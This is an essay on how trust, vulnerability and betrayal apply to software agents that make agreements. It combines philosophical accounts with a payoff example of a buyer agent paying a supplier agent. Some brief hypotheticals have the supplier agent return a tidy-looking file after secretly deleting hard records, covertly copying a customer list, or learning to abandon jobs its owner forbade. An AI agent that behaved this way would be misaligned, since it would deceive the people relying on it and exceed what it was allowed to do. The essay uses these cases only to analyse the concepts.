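# Trust as vulnerability: how agents model reliance on others to keep agreements

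## What does it mean to be vulnerable to someone you trust?

Trusting someone means, roughly, counting on them for something that matters when they could still fail to do it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied trust among people for decades. Computer scientists took it up in the 1990s, as they began to design programs that deal with one another. All these fields share the idea that whoever trusts is vulnerable, because they stand to lose something if the other party does not perform. The researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone turned that idea into a model for software.

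In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue goals its owner has given it. A multi-agent system is a set of agents, sometimes including people, that act on their own and affect one another's results. Researchers often write that an agent "believes" or "wants" something, meaning that the program stores information and goals and uses them to choose its actions. These words don't necessarily imply that it has an inner life.

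When one company writes every agent in a system, its engineers can at least try to make all of them keep their agreements. Agents with different owners come with no such assurance, because each serves its own owner, who usually cannot inspect the other agents' code. A supplier may take a payment and then drop the job for a better-paid one, or fail because it overrated its own skill. The chapter *Risk and Trust* recounts that Thomas Hobbes used "trust" to mean rational confidence in other people's cooperation when a powerful authority safeguards it. Agents on an open network may have no such authority, or only courts that are too slow and expensive for a small job.

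### One purchase, two agents

Suppose that a buyer agent, X, needs a messy dataset cleaned. X can do the job itself for a net gain of 20, or pay a supplier agent, Y, 40 in advance for a result worth 100. X gains 60 if Y delivers and loses 40 if Y does not, assuming that by then X has no time left to do the work.

| X's choice | Y delivers | Y does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Y 40 in advance | 60 | −40 |
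| Do the job itself | 20 | 20 |

X relies on Y once it acts on a plan that works only if Y delivers, even if it isn't sure that Y will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the philosopher Richard Holton's view that relying on something to happen only requires planning on it, which people often do despite doubts.

Vulnerability is X's exposure to loss if Y fails, while risk also depends on how likely that loss is. X would gain 20 by doing the job itself and lose 40 if it relied on Y and Y failed, so its vulnerability is 60, whether Y fails one time in three or one time in a thousand. A better record for Y lowers the risk but doesn't change the vulnerability. The vulnerability falls only if a failure would cause X a smaller loss, for instance because X has been promised a refund.

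Y violates the agreement if it fails to do what the agreement requires. X is vulnerable from the moment it pays, even if Y never violates the agreement. Loss and violation can also occur separately. If the agreement excuses Y during a power cut, X may lose 40 without a violation. If Y delivers a day late but X does not need the data until next week, Y has violated the agreement but X has lost nothing.

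Not every interaction with another agent has this structure. *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes a test that a robot could run on a table of payoffs like the one above. The trustor (the party that trusts) must act before the trustee or at the same time. If the trustor takes the trusting action, its result must depend heavily on what the trustee does; here the two results lie 100 apart. If it takes the other action, its result must depend little or not at all on the trustee; here X gets 20 either way. The trustor must also do best when it trusts and the trustee comes through, less well when it doesn't trust, and worst when it trusts and the trustee lets it down. The payoffs of 60, 20 and minus 40 meet this condition. Wagner and Arkin set the thresholds for "heavily" and "little" by hand, so the test can give different results on borderline cases. They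 also require the trustor to think it sufficiently probable that the trustee will come through, but how probable is enough is a separate problem.

### Exposed, aware, accepting

Several influential definitions of trust explicitly include vulnerability. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier offered a first approximation of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. Her reasons for including good will relate to betrayal, and other philosophers dispute them.

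Three more definitions come from research on organisations and machines. Hannibal (2022) quotes them side by side in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, a dissertation on trust between people and robots. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" because one expects them to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Not So Different After All* (Rousseau and colleagues, 1998) compares accounts from several disciplines and defines trust as a psychological state in which one intends to accept vulnerability because one expects good things of the other's intentions or behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which is about people who depend on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach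 their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

These accounts use the idea of vulnerability differently. Lee and See treat it as a feature of the situation that can exist without anybody noticing. Mayer and his co-authors describe the trustor's willingness to be vulnerable, and Rousseau and colleagues describe an intention to accept vulnerability, which is hard to form without first noticing the vulnerability. The word therefore covers three facts about X: that it is exposed to Y, that it knows this, and that it accepts it.

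X can be exposed to a loss without detecting it. Suppose its owner has programmed it to assume that a payment service holds the 40 until Y delivers, but the money actually goes straight to Y. X could then lose the full 40, a loss its calculations leave out. Harm can also go unnoticed after Y delivers. Baier thought that the special vulnerability of trust lay in harm one has not yet noticed, or in disguised ill will, because the trusted party usually has some discretion over how to do the job. Y might delete every difficult record and return a file that looks tidy, and X would then record a gain of 60 on data worth much less.

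X can also know of its exposure without accepting it. An hour after paying, it learns how the payment service really works, so it demands its money back and starts cleaning a copy of the dataset itself in case Y never answers. Baier gives a human parallel in shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have to keep buying there, but with suspicion and anxiety. In her terms, they still rely on the shop but no longer trust it. Wagner and Arkin use the term "forced trust" for cases where every available action puts the trustor at risk. This seems to fit the shoppers, who would then count as trusting in Wagner and Arkin's terms but not in Baier's.

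In the simple case, acceptance means that X knows about the minus 40, pays anyway, and lets Y do the work. Baier did not think acceptance always requires such knowledge. Her examples of trust include an infant's trust in its parents, and an infant has no idea of the power they hold over it. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) replied to a critic that she had never meant a voluntary act of acceptance or conscious thoughts of possible betrayal. By acceptance she also meant an attitude close to welcoming one's situation, in contrast to feeling anxious or resentful about it. Hannibal, by contrast, makes trust depend on whether the trustor "voluntarily agrees to accept vulnerability", which appears to exclude the infant.

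Baier's version is the more convincing one for people. Passengers fall asleep on trains among strangers without agreeing to anything, and it would be odd to deny that they trust those strangers. But her version gives a software designer little to work with. Most programs would show no anxiety in any circumstances, so its absence in a program that never computed the minus 40 is no evidence that the program accepted that loss. X's owner can tell whether X accepted a possible loss or overlooked it only if X represented that loss somewhere.

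### Before trust, in it, or after it?

Hannibal argues that vulnerability is a precondition of trust. She starts from the form "A trusts B to do C" and asks in what circumstances a meeting between A and B counts as trust, rather than the more usual question of what properties B must have. This lets her study trust in robots without first settling whether a robot has a mind. Her example is *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance in which the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay held each other in balance with a drawn bow for about four minutes, the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart. In Hannibal's terms, there was risk because harm was possible, uncertainty because neither artist could be sure it would not happen, and vulnerability because Abramović was open to it. She argues that nobody would need trust without vulnerability, since a person who could meet all their goals unaided would have no need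 to trust anyone.

The payoffs partly support her view. Suppose Y offers to return the 40 if it fails, early enough for X to do the job itself. X then ends with 60 or 20, never less than it would have had alone, so it can hire Y without deciding whether to trust it. One of the standard situations in Wagner and Arkin's test has the same structure. The trusting action brings the trustor 13 or 6, the other action always brings 6, and the situation is classified as not demanding trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would likewise have no need to trust people if there were a guarantee that they would pull through.

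X is not exposed to Y until it pays, though, because Y cannot affect the 20 before then. This makes the exposure look like a consequence of trusting. In *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust*, Mackenzie (2020) allows that vulnerability can be both a cause and a result of trust. People trust because they already depend on others, and trusting opens them to betrayal and exploitation that they did not face before. Her example is Fiona McFarlane's novel *The Night Guest*, in which Ruth, a widow in her seventies who lives alone, lets a stranger named Frida take over her household and banking because Frida says the government sent her as a carer. Ruth's frailty and isolation lead her to trust Frida, and that trust gives Frida the means to rob her. X's case is milder but has the same pattern. X goes to Y because it can get only 20 by its own efforts, and once it has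 paid, Y can leave it at minus 40.

Hannibal could reply that a precondition need not come earlier in time. She follows the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh in treating vulnerability as something that arises when two parties engage with each other, not as a property either already has. Her claim would then be that every act of trust exposes the trustor, and the timing of the payment does not contradict that. This leaves open whether vulnerability is also part of trust. Her own definition suggests that something close to it is, because under that definition accepting vulnerability turns a risky situation into a case of trust, and at one point she calls vulnerability a "constitutive" element. The disagreement mostly disappears if each answer is about a different thing. X's need for help comes before trust, its acceptance of a possible loss is part of trust, and its actual exposure to Y comes from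 acting on that trust.

Hannibal also used an online survey to look for a link between vulnerability and trust. In its scenarios, participants shopped for clothes with help from a humanoid robot that committed a minor breach concerning money, privacy or transparency. Participants reported feeling vulnerable, and this feeling correlated with how they rated the robot on trust. In a follow-up on the privacy scenario, it correlated only slightly with whether they would deal with the robot again. This is weak evidence that vulnerability is a precondition for trust, because the survey measured people's awareness of vulnerability after a breach, whereas the argument concerns their exposure before one. Hannibal presents the first survey as a proof of concept and leaves the direction and strength of the link to later work.

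### Trusting, acting on trust, and deserving it

Most of these definitions make trust an attitude. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, held that it is at once a belief, a feeling and an intention. Paying Y 40, however, is something X does at a particular moment. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model separates the attitude, the decision and the act. The distinction is useful because X can have the attitude without the act. X may rate Y highly and be willing to pay in advance, but never pay because its owner has frozen the budget. X then has the willingness that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman describe without being exposed to any loss.

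X can also rely on Y without expecting Y to deliver. X's owner may order it to use Y even though X estimates that Y is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a human case called "therapeutic trust", in which parents lend teenagers the family car, believing that they may well misuse it but hoping that being trusted will make them more responsible. X's payment records alone don't show whether X expected Y to deliver, had no choice, or was trying to encourage better behaviour.

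Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of Y. At a minimum, it means that Y is competent and willing to do the job. X's trust need not match Y's trustworthiness, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for example because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded, because the trustee really is trustworthy. If Y has forged convincing references, X's trust may be justified and X may still end at minus 40. X may also pay a careless supplier on no evidence, get lucky, and end with 60.

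Wrongly refusing to trust someone is harder to notice than wrongly trusting them. Hannibal cites the philosopher Naomi Scheman's view that trusting the untrustworthy is generally imprudent, while refusing to trust the trustworthy typically does them an injustice. The one who refuses also loses out. If X turns down a supplier that would have delivered, X ends up with 20 instead of 60. No one has broken an agreement, and X may never learn that the supplier would have delivered.

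## When is a broken agreement a betrayal, and when only a disappointment?

Suppose X pays and Y never delivers. X ends at minus 40 whether Y dropped the job for a better-paying customer or lost its servers in a flood. Between people, a customer could fairly accuse the supplier that chased better pay of letting them down, but would have little to hold against the one that was flooded. People can also upset others' plans without owing them anything. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

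In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman stipulates that Y disappoints X's trust whenever it doesn't do what X trusted it to do, whatever the reason. Betrayal depends on more than that, so either can happen without the other. If Y delivers only because somebody forces it to, it has betrayed X's trust without disappointing it. Y can also disappoint X's trust without betraying it when keeping to the letter of a promise would hurt X. Suppose Y has promised to clean a dataset for X, but finds that following the instructions exactly would erase the records X needs most. Y cannot reach X, so it stops. X gets no file, but on Hinchman's view Y may have stayed true to its promise.

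Most philosophers of trust explain how betrayal is possible by treating trust as reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what else is needed. Kirton (2018) calls this the "Reliance plus" view and argues against it in the thesis *Matters of Interpersonal Trust*. Theorists who equate trust with a favourable estimate of risk add nothing to reliance, so they have no obvious way to distinguish the disappointment of Kant's neighbours from the betrayal of a cheated customer.

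### Good will, resentment and self-interest

One possible difference is whether the person was relying on the other's good will, which is part of Baier's definition of trust, or on their habits, fear or greed. A customer can rely on the same person in both ways. After the poisonings in Baier's example, shoppers might count on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard the shelves, and also trust him to want them unharmed. If he turned out not to care whether they lived, he would have betrayed them, because they were counting on his good will.

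Relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust, however. Holton pointed out in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on it too. Kirton's later paper *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* gives a similar example, in which a student, Maria, lies about deadlines and poverty to get her flatmate Izzy to buy her dinner. Maria relies on Izzy's kindness, but if Izzy comes home without any food, Maria can hardly complain of betrayal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zac Cogley revised the account by requiring the trustor to believe that the other person owes them good will, which a trickster does not believe.

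Enemies are a harder problem because, as Baier herself observes, soldiers who surrender under a white flag trust the other side not to fire, even though it may hate them. She allowed that the good will might be minimal. Karen Jones at first defended a version of the idea and widened good will to include conscientiousness, but she later gave the idea up because good will that broad would mean little more than having some positive motive. X's purchase raises the same difficulty. Y has never dealt with X before, wants the 40, and has no feelings about X in particular. If a human supplier in that position pocketed the money, most people would still call it worse than a disappointment.

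Holton argued that the trustor's attitude is what distinguishes trust from other reliance. He borrowed P. F. Strawson's notion of a participant stance, in which one person treats another as someone who can deserve gratitude or resentment, rather than as machinery to work around. For Holton, trust is reliance from within that stance. On this account Maria doesn't trust Izzy, because she is using Izzy rather like a vending machine. A trickster may be furious when a victim escapes, but Holton would presumably compare that to kicking the machine.

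The philosopher Katherine Hawley agreed that trust requires the participant stance but held that it also requires something more. In an example of hers that Kirton retells, one partner in a couple comes to rely on the other to cook dinner. It makes sense for the first partner to feel grateful when dinner is made. But if one evening it isn't, they have no grounds for feeling betrayed unless the other had committed to cooking. This is so even if they rely on the other and regard them as fully responsible.

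Russell Hardin's (2002) "encapsulated interests" account explains trustworthiness by self-interest. Trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going, which gives them a reason to treat the trustor's interests as part of their own. The account suits trade because a supplier that hopes for X's order every week has a reason to clean this week's file properly, and X can work that out while knowing little else about the supplier.

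The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample to Hardin's account is an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them around for his sexual daydreams. He is trustworthy on Hardin's account because he has an interest in keeping the relationship and looks after most of their interests, but the women would disagree if they knew his motive. Similarly, a supplier could reliably deliver error-free files every week because each order lets it secretly copy X's customer list, and X would still be wrong to trust it.

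One-off deals are also a problem for Hardin. If Y will never meet X again, Y has no relationship to protect, yet taking the 40 and vanishing still looks like betrayal. Hardin could reply that X was foolish to trust Y, which may be true, but Y can betray X even if X's trust was foolish.

### The colleague who brings too much lunch

On Hawley's 2019 account, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Distrust is therefore different from simply not relying on someone. X doesn't rely on a weather service to clean its data, but it doesn't distrust the service either, because the service never committed to doing so.

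Her main example, from 2014, is a colleague who misjudges quantities and reliably brings too much lunch to work. A co-worker eats the leftovers and stops bringing food. One day the colleague happens to bring the right amount, and the co-worker goes hungry. The co-worker has no complaint against anyone, having relied on a habit.

Hawley then changes the story so that the two regularly enjoy eating together, the colleague describes the next day's lunch, and the co-worker says how much they are looking forward to it. If the colleague fails to bring lunch, the co-worker can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology, to the extent that these conversations involved a commitment.

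The comparison is useful because so much can stay the same. The colleague can bring food just as regularly in both stories, so the co-worker's prediction is equally reliable, and the co-worker is equally hungry when it fails. The colleague may be just as fond of the co-worker when there are only leftovers, which counts against the idea that good will is what that story lacks. The co-worker may be just as grateful for them, which counts against the same idea about the participant stance. But Hawley adds a companionable lunch along with the commitment, so a critic could attribute the sense of betrayal to the companionship.

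Suppose Y tidies a public dataset every Friday for its own purposes and posts the result for anyone to download. X plans its week around the download. If Y stops, X loses something it relied on but has no grounds for complaint against Y. X would have grounds if it had paid Y 40 to supply the same file on the same day. The difference doesn't depend on friendship or on Y's feelings.

This is why the commitment account suits agreements better than its rivals. Making an agreement means taking on a commitment, so both parties can know in advance which failures would count as violations. X does not have to find out what Y feels or wants, which X usually can't do. Strangers and enemies can make commitments, just as friends can. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) extends the idea to public officials: trusting them is mainly a judgement about what their commitments are and whether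 they are fulfilling them, and less about whether they are motivated to serve anyone's interests. Commitments are also fairly easy to write down, and computer scientists have built formal logics around them.

A commitment need not be explicit. Hawley thought that people can acquire commitments through roles, conventions and mutual expectations unless they warn others not to rely on them. This helps explain why people so often argue about whether something was a betrayal. Even when they agree on everything that happened, they may disagree about whether anyone had a commitment.

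### Feeling betrayed when nobody broke a promise

Kirton thinks that broken commitments and betrayal occur without each other more often than Hawley's account allows. One of his cases comes from Judith Herman's book *Trauma and Recovery*. A navy veteran had spent about twelve hours in the water after his ship sank. The rescuing destroyer took the officers out of the lifeboats first, although they were already relatively safe, and left the men clinging to a raft for another six or seven hours. Some of them drowned. The veteran found this harder to bear than the enemy attack, yet his own side had followed its procedure, which Kirton says the veteran understood. Kirton's other case is a couple who agree that neither owes the other fidelity. One of them sees someone else, and the other feels betrayed anyway.

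Kirton considers three replies that a defender of Hawley could make. The first is that the feelings of betrayal are real but nobody has betrayed anyone. Kirton accepts the distinction but says it does not answer his question, which is why trusting makes people liable to feel betrayed at all. The second is that there was an implicit commitment, to rescue everyone equally or to stay faithful. Kirton finds this ad hoc, and adds that the explicit understanding was meant to rule out such commitments. The third is that the veteran and the lover mistakenly believed there was a commitment. Kirton answers that both knew there was none.

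That last answer is shaky in the veteran's case. In the passage Kirton quotes, the psychotherapist accepts the procedure as normal military order, while the patient is "horrified at the realization" that his own people considered him expendable. The word "realization" suggests that he had believed otherwise until then. The couple are a better counterexample because they discussed the matter and agreed.

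Kirton's alternative starts from the psychology of attachment. John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth studied how small children react when a caregiver leaves them with a stranger and then comes back. Kirton argues that adults keep a version of the child's need. They want to matter to particular people and to their groups, not just be useful to them. A failure of trust feels like betrayal when it seems to show that they don't matter. The lover had become attached despite the agreement, and the agreement could not undo that. The trickster never let the victim's opinion of him matter, so the victim cannot reject him.

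One objection is that people trust plumbers without being attached to them. Kirton replies that they are attached to the wider group, and that a plumber who lets them down can make them feel worthless to it. This may be true of some customers, but it seems more than is needed to explain why many others are annoyed about a failed boiler repair.

Kirton also claims that commitments bind partly because breaking them could cause a sense of betrayal. If a colleague promises someone a copy of his self-produced album, and that person doesn't care about it at all, Kirton thinks the promise isn't binding. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't separate not wanting the album from not being open to hurt. A borrower still has to repay a lender who can't feel rejected, as long as the lender wants the money. For agreements, Hawley's account is still the better guide to when one party has wronged the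 other, but Kirton's helps explain why a broken agreement hurts, sometimes even when nobody has done wrong.

### Commitments to something other than the trustor

Bennett, in *Demoralising Trust*, keeps the idea of commitment but distinguishes two kinds. A normative commitment is an undertaking, such as a promise, that binds people whether or not they still care about it. A psychological commitment is an attachment to a person, project or value that gives people reasons of their own to act. For Bennett, trusting someone means depending on them and being confident that a commitment of theirs will motivate them, whether or not they owe it to the trustor. For example, one conference organiser may trust another to think carefully about the speaker introductions because the other cares about running a good conference, even though nobody promised to do so.

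Bennett objects that Hawley's account leaves out motive. In one example, Charlie agrees to have dinner with a friend on Thursday, forgets, and then accepts David's invitation for the same evening. The friend isn't worried, because David's invitation is to the same dinner. Charlie will do what she committed to do, but only by accident, and Bennett denies that this is evidence of her trustworthiness. A defender of Hawley could answer that a buyer mostly cares about the result. X makes its 60 even if Y cleans the file only because Y mistook X's order for somebody else's. But X would be unwise to count on the same mistake next week, so even on Hawley's account it has a reason to care about Y's motive.

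Bennett also argues that some of the worst failures of trust involve no wrongdoing. For example, Andrea and Ben are close friends until Andrea spends a year abroad. Ben's tastes change, he stops finding her jokes funny, and the friendship fades despite his efforts to save it. Andrea had trusted him to remain her friend. Ben disappointed that trust, but he could have kept up the friendship only by pretending. Bennett calls this "innocent disappointment" and uses it to answer Kirton. The hurt partner in the casual couple believed the other was psychologically committed to exclusivity, but that commitment had either faded or never existed. In Bennett's view, the partner was painfully disappointed but not betrayed. Bennett and Kirton disagree partly because Kirton uses "betrayal" for the feeling and Bennett uses it for a culpable act.

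Formal agreements are hard to fit into this account, since people often ask for a promise or a contract because they don't trust the other party. Bennett therefore offers a restrictive version, in which only psychological commitments count, and a wider one that includes promises and contracts. Under the restrictive version, X does not trust Y if X expects Y to deliver only because the contract obliges Y to. That sounds too strict, because traders who keep their word no matter what seem like people to trust. Bennett could reply that such traders have a psychological commitment to keeping their word.

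Bennett is closer to Hawley on the link between promises and betrayal than this suggests. If a stranger in a café steals a laptop, the owner can resent it, but Bennett thinks feeling betrayed would be misplaced. If the stranger had first promised to watch the laptop, the owner would be right to feel betrayed.

### Watching the other party

Many philosophers hold that a person who closely monitors someone can still rely on them but no longer trusts them. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a person to drive straight home from work and then secretly follows the car. By the end of the journey, the follower no longer seems to trust the driver. A little checking is compatible with trust, and so are some precautions. Parents who lend a teenager the car and buy extra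 insurance, for example, can still trust the teenager. Nobody has said exactly how much monitoring is too much. X could probably test a sample of fifty cleaned records and still trust Y, but if each of Y's edits had to be approved before the next, there would be nothing left to trust Y with.

Distrust doesn't protect people from betrayal, although one argument for this view is that people who monitor and constrain others closely enough can only be disappointed. In Hawley's example, Jesus distrusted Judas, and Judas still betrayed him. A suspicious spouse who checks the other's messages and finds an affair is also betrayed. The commitment account explains this better. The follower trusts the driver less when relying on watching the car instead of on the driver's word, but the driver still has a commitment and can break it.

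Relying on someone's word may not amount to trust either. MacKenzie and Moore (2024), in *As if trust*, describe a man whose contractor is supposed to finish a job in two weeks. The man doesn't trust the contractor, and lacks sufficient warrant to, but he acts as if he did. If he believes that the contractor has made a commitment and builds his plans on it, Hawley's definition seems to count him as trusting. Kirton's thesis offers a solution by dividing trust into an activity, relying on someone, and a state of mind, feeling assured about them. Distrust is then wariness, the opposite of assurance, and a wary person can still rely on someone. This is a serious objection to reliance-plus accounts of the attitude of trust. It is a weaker objection to Hawley's explanation of betrayal, since the contractor would wrong the man by taking his deposit and disappearing, however wary the man was.

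### Can one program betray another?

The accounts above are about people. If X and Y are programs, each gives a different test for whether X's reliance on Y could be trust that Y might betray.

| Account | What it would require of X and Y |
|---|---|
| Baier | Y can bear X good or ill will |
| Holton | X can regard Y as a fitting target of resentment |
| Hardin | Y has a stake in keeping X's custom |
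| Hawley | Y can take on a commitment |
| Kirton | X needs to matter to Y or to a group |
| Bennett | Y acts for reasons that come from something it is committed to |

Hardin's condition is the easiest to build, since an engineer can program Y to take future orders into account. Kirton's is the hardest, because he says that someone with no need for attachment could not suffer betrayal, and nothing in X's task gives it such a need. Holton's account is also hard to apply to software. X can lower its rating of Y after a failure, but it could do so without resenting Y.

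Durante (2010), in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, sets out and then rejects the arguments for applying only the concept of reliance, not trust, to artificial agents. According to these arguments, trust belongs with free will, responsibility and repentance, which are usually thought to be unique to people. People decide whom to trust largely by judging motives and intentions, and a program may have none. When a program's code is open to inspection, people can see that it follows rules, so it does not seem to choose whether to keep an agreement. It also feels no remorse after breaking one, does not notice disapproval, and does not fear punishment.

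Durante answers most of these points by looking for substitutes. He thinks a third party that both sides trust can make up for the missing repentance by recording and publishing each failure. A sanction can take away opportunities without having to frighten anyone. For example, a marketplace can send Y fewer jobs after each failure until Y gets none. The published record would probably be more useful to X than an apology, because X can use it to choose its next supplier. But a database entry doesn't give an injured person what they often want, which is for the offender to recognise the wrong.

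Durante follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who argues that whether a program has free choice depends on the level at which an observer studies it. A user who cannot see the code meets something that interacts, changes its own state and learns, while a programmer reading the code sees fixed rules. Publishing Y's code could therefore turn Y from an agent into a mere mechanism without altering Y. That is tolerable for judging how much uncertainty X faces, which depends on what X knows, but odder for judging whether Y betrayed X. The contrast between user and programmer has also weakened since 2010, because developers of large language models can inspect every number in a model and still be unable to predict what it will do.

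A less demanding notion of trust can include programs. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker describes "default trust", the largely unreflective expectation that others will behave as they should in settings where everyone knows what to expect. People sometimes direct it at a whole system rather than at anyone in particular. Software agents can act on such expectations without resenting anyone. Barbara Grosz and colleagues simulated agents that had committed to group work and then received other job offers. The researchers could vary the number of offers separately from "social consciousness" factors such as reputation. They could therefore define precisely how seriously an agent takes its commitments, but not whether it wrongs its partners by breaking them.

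The two sides would accept different evidence. Those who reserve trust for people would want signs of motive: that Y understood X's disapproval, regretted the failure, or could have chosen otherwise in some sense that its code does not determine. A complete log of Y's decisions would not persuade them, and they might take it as confirmation that Y was only following rules. Durante would accept the log, because he looks for decisions that others can trace, feedback from past failures, and behaviour that outsiders cannot fully predict.

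Durante insists on that last condition because complete predictability would leave only reliance. Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, whom he quotes, want artificial agents to be "boringly predictable" for public safety. If their advice succeeded completely, he would have to say that the relationship no longer involved trust.

People's reactions also cannot settle whether a broken agreement is a betrayal or only a disappointment. Durante cites a claim by Jean Camp, Cathleen McGrath and Helen Nissenbaum that people react in much the same way to betrayals by other people and to computer failures, but people also get angry at printers, which cannot betray them.

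Paul Faulkner's distinction between two kinds of trust, described in the Internet Encyclopedia, resolves some of the disagreement. Predictive trust is relying on another party and believing they will come through, and its failure warrants only disappointment. Affective trust adds the expectation that the other party ought to come through and will do so because they ought to. Y can certainly disappoint X's predictive trust, but betrayal is easiest to find between their owners, since X's owner may have affective trust in Y's owner.

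Suppose Y's owner programmed Y to abandon any job when a better-paid one appeared, and then accepted X's 40. The owner has betrayed X's owner, and Y's motives hardly matter. The case is harder if Y's owner had forbidden Y to abandon jobs this way and Y learned to do it anyway. There is still a violation and a loss of 40, but if Y cannot betray anyone, there may have been no betrayal.

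## Is trust anything more than an estimate of probability?

Economists and game theorists have mostly treated trust as a forecast and set betrayal aside. On this view, if Y's record suggests it delivers seven times in ten, X's trust in Y is 0.7, or the decision X bases on that figure. Y's skill, motives and circumstances matter to X only because they affect the figure.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known version of this view in 1988. He defined trust as a particular level of subjective probability, meaning one agent's own estimate of how likely another is to perform some action. He added that when we call someone trustworthy, we implicitly mean that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

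How high the probability must be depends on what the trustor could win or lose. The sociologist James Coleman compared trusting to placing a bet in his *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). His rule is that a rational person takes the bet if the odds of winning are higher than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. Cohen (2014) quotes this rule in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*.

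Let p be the probability that Y delivers, G what X gains if it does, and L what X loses if it doesn't, with G and L both measured against not trusting Y. On average X gains pG and loses (1 − p)L, so it should rely on Y if pG > (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives Coleman's condition:

p/(1 − p) > L/G, or equivalently p > L/(L + G).

In the original purchase, X gets 60 instead of 20 if Y delivers, so G is 40. X gets minus 40 instead of 20 if Y fails, so L is 60. The odds must therefore be better than 60 to 40, so p must exceed 0.6.

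X should measure its gain and loss from the 20 it could earn by doing the job itself. If it measured from zero, the gain would be 60 and the loss 40, and X would pay Y whenever p exceeded 0.4. But at p = 0.5, paying Y would leave X with 10 on average instead of 20.

| Terms of the purchase | Gain | Loss | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X pays 40 in advance | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| The same, but a missed deadline costs X a further 100 | 40 | 160 | 0.80 |
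| X pays 10 in advance and 30 on delivery | 40 | 30 | 0.43 |
| X pays all 40 on delivery | 40 | 20 | 0.33 |

If X puts Y's chance of delivering at 0.7, it should pay 40 in advance for the ordinary job but not for the urgent one. In Gambetta's terms, Y is trustworthy for the first job but not the second, although X's opinion of Y is the same. The rule also assumes that losing 160 is four times as bad as losing 40. If losing 160 would bankrupt an owner, the formula should use numbers that reflect how much each outcome matters to that owner instead of sums of money.

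### Which bets count as trust?

In 1958, the psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed a narrower definition, which Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote and criticise in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. For Deutsch, people trust when they expect something to happen and act on that expectation, while believing that their loss if they are wrong (L) would be greater than their gain if they are right (G).

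The first two purchases in the table pass this test, but the third doesn't. When X pays only 10 in advance, its possible loss falls to 30 while its possible gain stays at 40, so Deutsch's definition no longer counts the case as trust. Yet X still needs p to exceed 0.43, and it can still end at minus 10 if Y fails. It would be odd to say that X trusts Y when the possible loss is 41 but not when it is 39.

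Castelfranchi and Falcone object to this sudden boundary. They agree with Deutsch that a greater risk calls for more trust, but think small everyday risks call for some trust too. They credit Coleman with noticing that the definition excludes important examples. They also point out that the comparison depends on what one counts as harm. If missing the hoped-for benefit is itself a harm, then with every failure the trustor loses that benefit plus whatever they had already put in, and every act of reliance passes the test.

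However, their criticism goes too far in reading Deutsch as placing trust outside rational decision-making. His definition requires L to be greater than G, which is true exactly when the threshold is above one half. A buyer whose threshold is 0.6 and who estimates p at 0.7 therefore satisfies both Deutsch's definition and Coleman's rule.

Michael Bacharach and Gambetta later added the trustee's incentives. On their definition, a person trusts someone to do something if she acts on the expectation that he will do it when both know two things: she would have done better to act otherwise if he fails her, and her action gives him a selfish reason to fail her. Paying Y in advance meets this definition because Y can then keep the 40 without doing the work. Paying on delivery doesn't, because Y gets nothing until it delivers, even though X still loses 20 if Y turns out to be incompetent.

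Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that partners in a joint project rely on each other even when both want the same result. Sometimes the trustor's confidence gives the trustee a reason to perform, such as a chance to show what it can do. They are right that the definition is too narrow for trust in general, but it isolates the problem of temptation, and most experiments on trust use games in which the trustee can profit by letting the trustor down.

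### Williamson's case for dropping the word

If trust is a bet that the odds justify, the word "trust" may be unnecessary. The economist Oliver Williamson drew this conclusion in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), where he discussed one of Coleman's own examples. A shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs, and a London banker agreed by telephone to lend him £200,000 without a contract or any paperwork.

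Coleman called this a clear case of trust. Williamson answered that the bank made the loan because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him. He argued that once we know this, saying that the banker also trusted the shipowner only "muddies the waters". Likewise, if X's logged estimate is 0.7 and its threshold is 0.6, the payment needs no further explanation.

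Williamson also thought the word "trust" could mislead, because it suggests that people are relying on something warmer than calculation. He reserved it for relationships between family, friends and lovers, who don't monitor each other, are inclined to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole instead of weighing each favour separately.

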